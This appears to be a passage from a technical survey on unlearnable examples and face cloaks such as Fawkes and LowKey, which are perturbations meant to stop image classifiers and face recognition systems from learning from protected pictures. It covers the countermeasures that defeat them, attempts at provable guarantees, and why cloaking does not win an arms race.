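Some countermeasures change how the network learns rather than altering the pictures. Dang and colleagues followed a ResNet-18 through training on protected CIFAR-10 pictures. For the first three passes through the data, the network learned something about the objects, and its accuracy rose on both the protected pictures and clean test pictures. After that it relied on the noise, and its accuracy rose sharply on the protected pictures but fell on the clean ones.

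Stopping after three passes keeps what the network has learned, but three passes are too few to train a good classifier. A lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, delays the collapse without removing its cause. To find out where the collapse starts, the researchers took layers from a network trained on clean pictures, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on protected pictures. Accuracy on clean pictures was higher when the frozen layers came from the first half of the network than from the second half. Once the early layers respond mainly to noise, they pass little else to the later layers.

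*Progressive Staged Training* uses this finding. After each pass, it measures how tightly the network's features cluster by class. Noise is simpler than objects, so very tight clusters are a warning sign. If the measure exceeds a threshold, the trainer returns to the last saved version of the network and multiplies the learning rate of layer i by

αᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(l − i/(βτ)))

where l is the number of layers, τ counts the warnings so far and β is a setting. Layers before position βτl almost stop learning. For CIFAR-10 the researchers set β to one half, so a single warning nearly freezes the first half of the network. The full procedure also uses greyscale and colour changes, and ends by fine-tuning every layer with them.

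This method raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 19.93% to 87.05% on error-minimising noise, from 6.82% to 85.08% on error-maximising noise, from 18.43% to 87.51% on autoregressive noise and from 21.86% to 78.86% on REM. It took four to five times as long as ordinary training. On images without noise, accuracy was 93.79% with the method and 92.41% without it, so a trainer could use it without checking for noise first.

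Dang and colleagues also tested a protector who adapted. When they simulated the greyscale and colour changes while computing error-minimising noise, the full procedure still reached 81.19% accuracy. When they simulated staged training, the noise failed even against ordinary training, which reached 91.57%. Perhaps staged training made the surrogate too good at recognising the pictures.

### The comparison of March 2026

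The noise in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* that reduces mutual information has the name MI-UE. Its design rests on a bound on the mutual information I between a network's features for clean pictures, g(X), and for protected ones, g(X′):

I(g(X), g(X′)) ≤ ½ E[log det Σ_Y] + H(g(X′) | g(X)) + constant and error terms

Σ_Y describes how spread out the protected features in class Y are, and H is the uncertainty about the protected features that remains once the clean ones are known. If H stays fixed, a protector can lower the bound by bunching each class's features together. MI-UE therefore adjusts the noise until features from the same class point in nearly the same direction and features from different classes point in different directions. The theorem assumes that the features in each class roughly follow a normal distribution. It also treats H as a constant, although changing the noise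 can change H, so the bound gives a reason for the design but doesn't guarantee that it works.

The table shows part of the comparison that Zhu and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. All numbers are clean accuracies.

| Noise | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, radius 8/255 | Image Shortcut Squeezing | AVATAR | D-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45% | 85.10% | 82.71% | 89.15% | 93.29% |
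| Error-minimising | 24.17% | 84.57% | 82.78% | 86.62% | 91.42% |
| Autoregressive | 17.41% | 84.54% | 82.79% | 88.38% | 91.11% |
| REM | 22.94% | 85.99% | 82.59% | 86.28% | 86.38% |
| SEM | 14.78% | 85.99% | 81.86% | 87.30% | 88.55% |
| MI-UE | 9.95% | 70.56% | 81.35% | 86.18% | 84.86% |

Against adversarial training at a radius of 6/255, MI-UE held accuracy to 45.55%, while every older kind of noise in the comparison allowed more than 76%. But this helps little if the trainer can use a different countermeasure. Image Shortcut Squeezing and AVATAR each raised accuracy above 80% on all eight kinds of noise tested, and D-VAE and LE, another method based on diffusion models, each exceeded 84% on all eight. The paper concludes that overcoming the best countermeasures remains an open challenge, and that this difficulty may be an intrinsic drawback of unlearnable examples.

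A protector should judge noise by the highest accuracy a trainer reaches despite it. MI-UE had the lowest such figure, 86.18%, which the trainer reached with AVATAR. The figure was 88.55% for SEM and above 90% for the rest. Even with MI-UE, most of the drop in accuracy comes from the countermeasure. Purifying pictures that carry no noise lowers accuracy from 94.45% to 89.15%, and MI-UE lowers it by about three more points.

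The protection failed if it was meant to make the pictures useless, because a classifier with 86% accuracy has clearly learned the classes. It still helps a company that wants to make unlicensed training less attractive, since the trainer loses eight points of accuracy and has to purify the pictures. That deterrent is weaker if the trainer can find clean pictures elsewhere.

### Starting from a pretrained model

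Some trainers defeat the noise unintentionally by fine-tuning a pretrained model. Li and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, and much of the protection disappeared. On CIFAR-10 with REM noise, a ResNet-18 reached 74.46% accuracy when it started from pretrained parameters, compared with 15.18% from random ones. With TUE, noise designed to transfer across training methods, accuracy rose from 10.67% to 82.72%, close to the 84.10% that the pretrained network reached on clean images. On CIFAR-100, a pretrained ResNet-18 reached 55.53% with error-minimising noise and 55.73% without it.

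Some noise did better in particular cases. With GUE, which uses a trained generator to produce the noise, a pretrained ResNet-18 reached only 23.17% accuracy on CIFAR-10. But a pretrained ResNet-50 reached 71.42%, so a protector who doesn't know the trainer's network cannot rely on the ResNet-18 result.

*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* found that freezing the early layers of a pretrained network weakens the noise further. Against autoregressive noise, a ResNet-18 reached 79.27% accuracy with the first two of its four blocks frozen, but only 12.41% with the last two frozen. The pretrained early layers respond mainly to the coarse structure of natural pictures. They produced almost identical features for a picture with and without noise (a cosine similarity above 0.98), so the noise hardly reached the layers that were still learning. This fits the finding behind Progressive Staged Training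 that good early layers keep the later ones from learning the noise.

Protectors can respond by computing the noise on a pretrained surrogate. Li and colleagues tried this with three older methods, and none kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 56%. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* reports accuracy as low as 28% when the protector had exactly the same pretrained parameters as the trainer, but 45% or more when the parameters differed. A protector will rarely know which parameters a trainer will download.

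Li and colleagues therefore designed noise that has to override what a pretrained network has already learned, whereas older noise only had to agree with the correct label. Their method, BAIT, first updates a pretrained surrogate on protected pictures with the correct labels. It then takes a picture from one class, adds the noise belonging to another class, and adjusts the noise until the surrogate gives the other class's label. For example, the surrogate has to classify a truck with cat noise as "cat". The method starts with wrong classes that the surrogate easily confuses with the right one and ends with the least similar.

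BAIT cut the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.40% on CIFAR-10, but only to 20.77% on CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%. It also withstood moderate compression, with accuracy at 27.48% at JPEG quality 20. At quality 10, accuracy rose to 68.08%, not far below the 73.95% for equally compressed pictures without noise. Li and colleagues object that such compression visibly damages the pictures. A trainer may not care how they look, but would care that accuracy is 16 points below what uncompressed clean pictures give. BAIT may also be vulnerable because it gives each class a single pattern, and averaging a class's pictures can reveal such patterns.

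*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* proposes a method called Shallow Semantic Camouflage. While computing the noise, it trains the surrogate so that the early-layer features of the protected pictures have statistics similar to those a pretrained model produces for the originals. This is meant to let the noise pass through the early layers and affect the later ones. With a pretrained ResNet-18 whose early layers were frozen, the method held accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 32.96%, compared with 65.19% for error-minimising noise.

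The paper then tested a trainer who had more strongly pretrained the early layers to recognise objects. Accuracy on the camouflaged noise rose to 47.17%, and to 55.29% with the strongest version of that pretraining. Both new designs restore much of the lost protection, but each is already known to weaken under at least one training setting.

### A learned set of edits

Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, tried to automate the choice of edits. They first trained a surrogate model on the protected pictures until it depended on the noise. An edit that makes this surrogate fail has probably damaged the noise, so they used gradients to search up to 18 kinds of edit for the combinations that raised the surrogate's loss most, with a penalty for changing a picture's content too much.

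On error-minimising noise, a ResNet-18 trained with these edits reached 80.0%, compared with 77.29% with edits sampled at random from the same set. UEraser, which used a fixed recipe of three kinds of edit, reached 83.88%. The researchers ran UEraser from APBench, a 2024 benchmark for comparing protections and countermeasures under the same conditions.

The learned edits carried over poorly to other noise. Edits chosen for error-minimising noise gave 22.10% accuracy on autoregressive noise, compared with 89.36% for UEraser, and UEraser was ahead on all six protected datasets. A new search on NTGA, another kind of noise, raised accuracy from 54.95% to 85.88%, still below UEraser's 90.21%. Trainers therefore do better with UEraser, a general recipe that is three years old, than with a search tailored to the noise, and they don't need to know which protection they are facing.

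### What the benchmarks leave out

Most of these results come from the small pictures of CIFAR-10. Larger pictures give a protector more pixels to alter, and some evidence suggests that this helps. On a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, Progressive Staged Training raised a ResNet-18's accuracy only from 14.81% to 40.54% on error-minimising noise, although it reached 72.18% on REM and 79.36% on block patterns. In experiments by Fu and colleagues on a similar subset, adversarial training raised accuracy on error-minimising noise from 1.26% to 63.40%. That was close to the 66.62% it gave on pictures without noise, but far below the 80.66% from ordinary training on them. Trainers may therefore lose considerably more accuracy on larger pictures.

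Tests usually assume that every training picture carries noise, which favours the protector. With error-minimising noise on 80% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, ordinary training gave 83.90% accuracy, compared with 19.93% when all the pictures carried it. A person who protects a few dozen photographs in a collection of millions is much closer to the mixed case. That person may still benefit if the network learns nothing from the protected pictures, but adversarial training can remove this benefit too. Fu and colleagues put REM on 80% of the pictures and trained adversarially with a radius of 4/255. Training on only the clean 20% gave 79.41% accuracy, and adding the protected pictures raised it to 88.09%. With a radius of 2/255, adding them made almost no difference.

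In most of the experiments, the trainer also sorts the pictures into the same classes as the protector. Someone who scrapes the pictures to sort them by location or owner would use other labels, which the noise might not match. Unlearnable Clusters, a 2023 method, addresses trainers who define their own labels, but the comparisons described here all test noise on the dataset's original classes.

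## Can anyone prove that data will stay unlearnable?

A protection that has beaten ten training methods can still fail against the eleventh. A proof could remove this uncertainty, but it would have to set an upper limit on the clean accuracy of every model in a stated class, however the trainer arrived at it:

A(θ) ≤ c for every θ in Θ

Here A(θ) is the clean accuracy of a network with parameters θ, c is the limit and Θ is the class. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) calls the highest accuracy in the class the data's *true learnability*.

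The value of such a guarantee depends on Θ. If Θ included every setting of a ResNet-18's parameters, it would include the settings that ordinary training on clean CIFAR-10 finds, so c could not be below about 95% for any perturbation. To be useful, Θ has to leave out those settings but include every setting that a trainer could realistically reach with the protected data.

### A limit for networks near a surrogate

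Wang and colleagues define their class by distance. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, which can serve as coordinates, so every network is a point and any two networks are some distance apart. The protector trains a surrogate on the protected data and certifies a region around it:

1. Add random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to all the surrogate's parameters, and measure the clean accuracy of the resulting network.
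2. Repeat this for 1,000 noisy copies and sort their accuracies.
3. Take the accuracy at a high percentile q̄, with a small allowance for sampling error, as the limit.

Now suppose that the trainer's network is also a random draw of this kind, but from a distribution whose centre lies up to a distance η from the surrogate. Its accuracy stays within the limit with probability at least q, provided that

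q̄ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ)

Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The formula holds because shifting a bell curve by η/σ standard deviations can raise the probability of any set of outcomes by only a limited amount. In the worst case, all the accurate networks lie in the direction of the shift, and their share grows from 1 − q̄ to 1 − q.

With q = 0.9, σ = 0.8 and η = 1, Φ⁻¹(q) is 1.28. Adding η/σ, which is 1.25, gives 2.53, so q̄ is about 0.994, and only about six of the 1,000 copies lie above that percentile. With σ = 0.25, the same radius would require a percentile so extreme that the protector would have to test tens of millions of copies. More noise allows a larger radius but ruins most of the sampled networks, which can make the limit look low even if the data is still learnable. The team trained the surrogate to tolerate noise in its parameters to reduce this problem.

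They also designed perturbations, called *provably unlearnable examples*, to lower the limit. These consist of error-minimising noise with one pattern per class, computed to keep the training loss low for many noisy copies of the surrogate at once. Making them for CIFAR-10 took about 40 hours on a graphics processor.

At the settings above, the certified limits were 13.72% for CIFAR-10, 1.52% for CIFAR-100 and 1.61% for a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure includes an adjustment of −0.68 points, which the team used to compare surrogates with different starting accuracies. Without the adjustment, the limit is 14.40%.

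Ordinary error-minimising noise gets almost the same certificate as the new kind. When the team trained new surrogates on finished CIFAR-10 perturbations, the limit was 14.33% for ordinary noise and 13.43% for the new kind. Without the adjustment, both were about 13.4%. Several countermeasures defeat ordinary error-minimising noise, so a low certified limit is evidently a poor guide to what a trainer can achieve.

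### Trainers outside the certificate

The certificate doesn't refer to any training method, which sounds like protection against all of them. But the training method determines where the network ends up, and nothing keeps it near the surrogate. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on protected CIFAR-10 pictures with several common methods and report these clean accuracies:

| Training method | Provably unlearnable examples | Ordinary error-minimising noise | No noise |
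|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout (blanks out part of each picture) | 12.05% | 14.42% | 95.18% |
| Mixup (blends pairs of pictures) | 24.66% | 17.79% | 95.21% |
| Fast AutoAugment (an automatically chosen set of edits) | 35.33% | 22.71% | 95.14% |
| Adversarial training, radius 8/255 | 85.03% | 85.06% | 84.97% |

Adversarial training removed the protection completely, and two of the other methods also exceeded the certified limit. These results don't contradict the certificate, because the networks are either outside the class it covers or among the draws it allows to exceed the limit.

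The certificate may not apply even to ordinary training. Wang and colleagues argue that the class covers it, because the same parameter differed by only about 0.01 between ten separately trained networks, much less than the noise they add. Over 11 million parameters, though, differences of 0.01 add up to a distance of about 33, and the certified radius is 1. The certificate covers networks that far away only as possible random draws, which is also all that its 90% probability describes. Training instead moves the parameters in directions that improve the network, which random noise in millions of dimensions almost never does.

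Fine-tuning shows how much the direction matters. The team took a network that had trained normally on the new perturbations and fine-tuned it on a clean fifth of CIFAR-10. Its accuracy rose from 11.62% to 72.37%, and most of the gain came within a distance of 1. The same procedure raised the certified surrogate only from 10.68% to 12.98%. The surrogate's special training apparently makes it hard to repair, but a trainer has no reason to copy that training. (A clean fifth of the data is valuable by itself. Fu and colleagues reached a higher accuracy by training on that much alone.)

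CSIRO, the Australian science agency where Wang works, promised a guarantee that holds "even against adaptive attacks or retraining attempts" in its press release *New research could block AI learning from your online content* (2025). The result for adversarial training contradicts this if "adaptive" has its usual meaning. The team's own summary describes a narrower guarantee, a probabilistic limit for classifiers inside the certified set.

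*UTOPIA* (2026) applies a similar approach to two-class tabular data. It proves that a classifier's weights on the real features shrink towards zero as the planted features become more dominant, and derives a limit on the expected accuracy of a classifier with noise in its parameters. These results again apply to a particular kind of classifier, and they don't cover what a trainer could do by cleaning the table first.

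### Raising the Bayes error

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, tried to avoid depending on any class of models. The *Bayes error* is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given kind of data:

E[ 1 − max over c of p(y = c | x) ]

If 70% of the pictures that look exactly like x are cats and 30% are dogs, the best guess is "cat", which is wrong 30% of the time. The Bayes error is the average of this unavoidable error over all pictures.

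Exact duplicates are rare, so the method estimates the probabilities from similar pictures. It counts the labels of each picture's neighbours, giving closer neighbours more weight. The protector then computes how changing each pixel value would affect the estimated error, and alters the pictures in small steps that raise the error, within a limit of 8/255. This effectively pushes pictures towards other classes until their neighbourhoods contain mixed labels. Differences in pixel values are a poor measure of similarity for photographs, so the team compared features from a ResNet-18 instead.

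On CIFAR-10, the estimate rose from 0.0565 to 0.2453. A ResNet-18 trained normally on the altered images reached 28.12% clean accuracy, and four other architectures reached 18.14% to 30.54%.

The proof supports much less than these results suggest. It establishes only that, with small enough steps, the procedure does not lower the estimate. It doesn't guarantee a minimum increase or set a limit on clean accuracy.

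A larger problem is that the Bayes error of the altered pictures only limits accuracy on those pictures, while the trainer wants to classify clean ones. Suppose cats are spread evenly between 1 and 3 on a line, and trucks between −3 and −1. The protector moves every example 1.5 towards the other class. Half of each class now lies in an overlap between −0.5 and 0.5, so no classifier can get more than 75% of the moved examples right. A classifier that splits the line at 0 reaches that limit, and it also gets every original example right.

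The true Bayes error of protected photographs is probably also far below the estimate of 0.2453. Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier can achieve, and a person labeling the pictures counts as a classifier. If people label 95% of the protected pictures correctly, the Bayes error is at most 5%. The estimate therefore reflects how well one ResNet-18 separates the classes, and a trainer can use a different model.

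Under adversarial training, accuracy on the Bayes-error pictures rose to 74.5%. Zhang and colleagues report this as 21.5 points below training on the original pictures, which implies about 96% on the originals. That is close to their result for ordinary training (95.12%), but adversarial training lowers accuracy even on clean pictures, to 84.97% in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. If the two groups used a similar radius, the perturbation would account for only about ten of the 21.5 points, which is still more than error-minimising noise achieves. Zhang and colleagues don't test compression or purification, which trainers have used successfully against other noise that resists adversarial training.

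### When the trainer also has clean data

The earlier experiments showed that most unlearnable examples do little once a trainer has enough clean pictures. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) proposes noise meant to keep a network from learning from the protected pictures even when they are a small share of the data, so that accuracy stays close to what training on the clean pictures alone would give.

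Adding images protected by the Bayes-error method to clean training data lowers a network's accuracy. With half of CIFAR-10 protected this way, a network reached 69.68% accuracy, compared with 91.16% when trained on the clean half alone. Adding images with error-minimising noise to the same clean half raised accuracy slightly, to 92.51%.

This is the method's most distinctive result, but it comes from the experiment. The proof adds little to it, because the extension to mixed data again guarantees only that the estimated Bayes error does not fall when some pictures have to stay unchanged. A trainer who can identify the protected pictures can discard them and return to 91.16%. Identifying them might be harder than with other noise, because the detection tests described earlier rely on patterns that a network learns unusually easily.

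### If people can read it, can a model learn it?

A general argument suggests that no legible picture can stay unlearnable. People still recognise the cat in a protected photograph, so some model must be able to as well. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) likewise treats human vision as evidence that classifiers can withstand small perturbations.

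On its own, this doesn't settle whether the protected pictures can teach a model anything. A person who recognises the cat learned about cats elsewhere. For small perturbations, however, two theorems can fill the gap. Suppose that the labels are correct, that the protector changes no pixel value by more than ε, and that some classifier on a finite list of candidates is almost always right even after changes of up to 2ε. A trainer with unlimited computing power could proceed as follows:

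1. For each candidate, count the protected pictures that it could misclassify after some further change of up to ε. Choose the candidate with the lowest count.
2. This count will be low. Any picture within ε of a protected one is within 2ε of the original, where the robust classifier on the list is almost always right, and the chosen candidate does at least as well.
3. Each original is within ε of its protected version, so the chosen candidate also labels almost all the originals correctly. This is the argument that Tao and colleagues used for adversarial training.
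4. With enough training pictures, the candidate also does well on new clean ones. By the kind of counting argument that Bubeck and colleagues use, the number of pictures needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

People would probably pass the test for 2ε. With the usual budget of ε = 8/255, 2ε is 16/255, which Wang and colleagues used as their normal budget for ImageNet. The argument therefore rules out an absolute guarantee that small perturbations will keep correctly labelled pictures unlearnable, if the trainer has enough of those pictures. It doesn't cover larger changes, such as those made by One-Pixel Shortcut.

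Having enough examples to identify a robust classifier also doesn't make the search practical. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is only about 693 for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, but checking them one by one would take more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. Bubeck and colleagues constructed an artificial task where this gap seems unavoidable. In that task, an ordinary classifier is easy to learn, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to find a robust one. But any algorithm that learns only from statistical averages over the data, as most training methods do, needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with input size.

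Nobody has shown that photographs resemble that task, and the record suggests that they mostly don't. Pretrained networks learn well from many protected pictures. When Li and colleagues replaced a ResNet-18's pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, the protection grew steadily stronger, so the pretraining was what had helped the network learn. Such networks are already known and take little compute. Pretraining was less useful on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, where a pretrained ResNet-18 reached 37.55% accuracy with error-minimising noise and 90.96% without it. People could read the digits just as easily with the noise, but this particular network mostly failed to learn them.

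### What a guarantee based on cost would need

A protector could try to prove that learning from the data takes a large amount of computation, rather than that it is impossible. Cryptography works this way, since someone with unlimited computing power could break most ciphers by trying every key.

*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) offers a model for such a claim, though it concerns perturbing the pictures a classifier labels. The claim requires an efficient procedure that perturbs examples so that no efficiently learned classifier can label them better than chance. The same procedure has to work against every such classifier, including those the protector has never seen. For training data, the equivalent claim would be that no trainer with a given budget can exceed a stated accuracy on clean data.

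Proving that data will stay unlearnable would require assuming that some problem is hard to solve. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg and colleagues (2019) built a task where finding a harmful perturbation is possible in principle but would require breaking standard cryptography. They also proved the reverse, that any such task implies that some problems in the class NP are hard on average, which is a stronger statement than P ≠ NP. Their result protects a classifier from perturbations, so someone protecting photographs would still need a way to connect a hard problem to learning from pictures that people can recognize at a glance.

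The budget would also have to include what the trainer can get from others. Pretraining an image model is expensive, but once someone has published one, every later trainer can use it for almost nothing. A claim about the cost of training from scratch would not cover trainers who start from a published model.

In measurements so far, countermeasures have not taken long to run. Even adversarial training, one of the slower ones, took Dang and colleagues only about five hours on CIFAR-10. The computing bill may deter someone with little money, but a company that trains large models could easily afford it.

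## Did face cloaks defeat face recognition?

Face cloaks defeated many of the recognition systems available when the cloaks were released, including commercial ones. They failed against models retrained on cloaked faces, and sometimes failed when the trainer switched to a different model. One uncloaked photograph online can also be enough to identify someone who has cloaked all the others.

### How a system recognises a face

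A classifier has one output per class, so its operator would have to retrain it for every new person. Face recognition systems avoid this with a *feature extractor*, a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. FaceNet, which Google published in 2015, uses 128 numbers. Cilloni, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Ulixes*, describe how it trains on three pictures at a time: two of the same person (a and p) and one of somebody else (n). The loss is

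L = max(‖f(a) − f(p)‖ − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖ + m, 0)

Here f gives the embedding and the bars mean distance. The loss is zero only when the stranger's picture is at least the margin m farther from a than the matching picture is. Pictures of one person therefore end up close together.

To name the person in a new photograph, the system goes through three steps:

1. Find the face, rotate and scale it so that the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard positions, and crop the picture.
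2. Compute the embedding.
3. Compare it with the embeddings of a *gallery* of pictures with known names, and return the name of the nearest one.

The trainer here is whoever scrapes the gallery and chooses or trains the feature extractor. Adding a person to the gallery takes no further training.

Suppose an embedding were a single number. Alice's ordinary photographs land near 0 and Bob's near 4. Alice cloaks everything she posts, so her gallery pictures land near 10. A security camera then takes a picture of her that lands at 0.5. Bob's pictures are about 3.5 away and Alice's cloaked ones about 9.5, so the system identifies her as Bob. If the gallery also holds one uncloaked picture of Alice at 1, that picture is only 0.5 away, and the system identifies her correctly however many cloaked ones there are.

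### Fawkes and LowKey

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, move a person's pictures towards those of someone else. Their tool searches a public dataset for a person whose average embedding is far from the user's. It pairs each of the user's photographs x with a picture x_T of that person, then solves

min over δ of Dist(Φ(x_T), Φ(x + δ)), with |δ| < ρ

Φ is the surrogate feature extractor, and |δ| measures how different the picture looks rather than how much any one pixel value changes. The other person does not have to be in the trainer's gallery, but the gallery does have to contain enough people for someone else to be nearer to the user's real face. With only two people in the model, 68% of the user's new photographs escaped recognition, compared with over 99% with more than six.

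The team tested Fawkes on three commercial services with 82 photographs of one of its own members. They uploaded 50 cloaked photographs and asked each service to identify the other 32, uncloaked ones. Cloaks computed on an ordinary surrogate protected 100% of the photographs from Microsoft's service, 34% from Amazon's and none from Face++, a Chinese system. Cloaks computed on an adversarially trained surrogate protected 100% from all three services.

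In *LowKey*, Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) objected that this test was far too easy. It used a gallery of 50 images and counted only the nearest match, although police often work from a list of suspects. The other Fawkes experiments mostly used classifiers trained on each person's pictures, whereas large systems search for the nearest embedding. The researchers also found that the cloaks left visible marks, which could look like a moustache or lines on the nose.

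Their own tool, LowKey, has no target person and pushes each picture away from its original:

max over x′ of ½ · mean over i of [‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(x′))‖² + ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(G(x′)))‖²] − α · LPIPS(x, x′)

The fᵢ are four surrogate models, A is the detection and alignment step, G is a blur, and LPIPS penalizes visible changes. Including A and G makes the cloak more likely to survive the trainer's ordinary processing.

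Cherepanova and colleagues cloaked the gallery pictures of 100 people in FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs. In the Amazon test, they added a million pictures of other people. The table shows the share of uncloaked test photographs that each service identified correctly for each cloak.

| Service and test | No cloak | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, nearest match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
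| Amazon, among the 50 nearest | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, nearest match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

The Fawkes figures are for the original version, since the test came before the April 2021 update. LowKey did less well on full-size photographs. In a smaller test with ten people, Amazon's face recognition still included the right person among the 50 nearest matches for 32.5% of photographs, even at LowKey's strongest setting. Cherepanova and colleagues warned that "specially engineered robust systems" might get around LowKey.

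### Retraining on cloaked faces

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built such a system. They used FaceScrub, with more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities, and put 70% of each person's pictures in the gallery. In each run, one person cloaked all of their gallery pictures and the other 529 cloaked none. The team repeated this with 20 people and measured how often the system misidentified that person's uncloaked test pictures. With WebFace, a standard feature extractor, the error rate was 55% to 77%, depending on the cloaking tool, compared with 8% for people without cloaks.

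The adaptive trainer took the pictures of 265 of the celebrities and ran many of them through the public cloaking tools, producing pairs of cloaked and uncloaked pictures labeled with the right name. The trainer added a temporary classifier to the extractor, trained the whole network to give both versions the same name, and then removed the classifier. Training was very short, at 500 steps of 32 pictures each. The resulting extractor made no more errors on people who used Fawkes or LowKey than on the average person. It did equally well on a second dataset of 150 celebrities not used in its training.

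Training a network to ignore face cloaks is much easier than adversarial training, in which the perturbation changes along with the model, because the network only has to ignore cloaks that are already fixed. A trainer might even do this by accident, since many people have both cloaked and uncloaked pictures online under the same name.

The team also trained a detector on pictures of 25 people and tested it on 20 others. For both Fawkes and LowKey, 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were cloaked, and it flagged 99.8% of the cloaked pictures. A detector trained only on Fawkes pictures worked just as well on LowKey, but one trained on LowKey found only 43.9% of Fawkes pictures. A trainer can use a detector to discard cloaked pictures. Police could also use one to pick out people who are trying to avoid recognition, which would leave those people worse off than if they had not cloaked their pictures.

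### Waiting for another model

A trainer who knows nothing about cloaks can still defeat them by changing the feature extractor. The original Fawkes (version 0.3) substantially raised the error rate only on WebFace, the model it used as its surrogate. Version 1.0 caused 100% error on its own surrogate and also worked on three older extractors. It failed on MagFace, a face recognition model from March 2021, and on a face-tuned version of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions. LowKey worked on MagFace but failed on the fine-tuned CLIP.

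The CLIP result took some work. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on uncloaked faces from 83% to over 95% but removed most of CLIP's resistance to cloaks. The team recovered it by averaging the parameters of the two models:

θ = 0.6 · θ_tuned + 0.4 · θ_CLIP

This model's error rate was 8% on uncloaked people and 16% on people who used LowKey. LowKey still doubled the error rate, but few people would consider that useful protection.

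These experiments are weaker evidence than they first appear that waiting for newer models defeats a cloak. MagFace and CLIP both came out before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP appeared in the same month as LowKey. The cloaks failed on models that the cloaks' developers had not allowed for, but those models already existed. A separate experiment with photographs of objects tests the effect of time more directly. The team altered the photographs to fool four image classifiers from around 2015, then tried them on later ones. A network from December 2015 classified 8% of the altered photographs correctly, and one from October 2020 classified 57% correctly. The later networks were also better on unaltered photographs, but by much less (83% compared with 76%).

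A trainer can switch to a more robust model without losing accuracy. Fawkes and LowKey tend to push pictures away from all real faces, so a search for a cloaked person finds no close match. The trainer can therefore run MagFace first and use the more robust model only when MagFace's confidence is low. With the threshold the team chose, fewer than 2% of ordinary pictures needed the second model, and overall accuracy was at least as high as MagFace's.

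Updating the cloak does little for someone who has already posted pictures, because the old pictures are enough to identify them. One model had a 100% error rate when all of a person's pictures had the new Fawkes cloak, but only 6% when half had the old cloak and half had the new one. A single uncloaked picture also greatly weakened the protection. Shan and colleagues had similarly found that Fawkes protected fewer than 39% of test pictures once more than 15% of a person's training pictures were uncloaked. They proposed a second account with pictures of someone else, altered to look like the user's real face to the model. This kept protection above 87% when under 31% of the user's pictures were uncloaked, but it assumed that the user knew the trainer's feature extractor.

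### Why no arms race follows

Shan and colleagues expected "cloaking techniques to similarly evolve over time to keep pace" with recognition systems. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that keeping pace would not help, and they set out the reason as a repeated game. Each round goes as follows:

1. The protector posts new pictures, using the best cloak available at the time.
2. The trainer copies them and stores them with all the pictures from earlier rounds.
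3. The trainer builds a model from any part of this collection, using any method known by then.
4. The trainer tries to identify the protector in a new picture without a cloak.
5. Both sides may change their methods before the next round.

Suppose that in round 8 the trainer finds a method that resists every cloak used up to round 5. The trainer can then build a gallery using only the pictures from rounds 1 to 5, so even an excellent new cloak in round 8 won't help the protector. The gallery will keep working for as long as the protector looks similar.

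Once somebody has copied a cloaked picture, the protector cannot improve the cloak on that copy. The cloak therefore has to withstand every new method that appears while the picture remains useful. If, for example, there were a 20% chance each year that a new method would defeat a given cloak, the chance of its lasting ten years would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

The order of moves explains this advantage, and it can also favor the person avoiding recognition. Someone who wears specially patterned glasses in front of a camera moves after the trainer has chosen a model, and can change the pattern if it stops working. Because Fawkes and LowKey had failed, Cilloni and colleagues chose to cloak the pictures a system tries to identify instead of the ones it learns from. This helps against automatic tagging at upload, but the cloak is fixed once the picture is posted, and a trainer can store the picture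 and try to identify it later.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need laws against invasive face recognition rather than better cloaks. They add that even a perfect cloak would come too late for most people, because a trainer can limit training to pictures from before the first cloaking tools existed.

### Do the premises hold?

The argument depends on faces changing slowly. That seems a safe assumption for adults, and the study cites earlier work in which pictures of people at 20 were enough to recognise them at 30. It is presumably less safe for children, whose pictures would become outdated sooner.

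The argument also depends on the trainer keeping the old pictures. If a law forced companies to delete them, a trainer who kept only embeddings could not run the pictures through a new extractor. Such laws are hard to enforce. *Protego* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that some jurisdictions have demanded that face search companies remove their citizens' data, but that differences between countries' rules hinder enforcement. The search engines it describes store the face pictures along with the web pages they came from.

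Retraining on cloaked samples also requires access to the cloaking tool. This was a realistic assumption, since Fawkes is open source and LowKey has a public website. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that a tool could add secret randomness for each user, so that learning to ignore one person's cloak would not help with another's, but they call designing such a tool an open problem. It would also not stop a trainer who waits, because waiting requires no cloaked samples.

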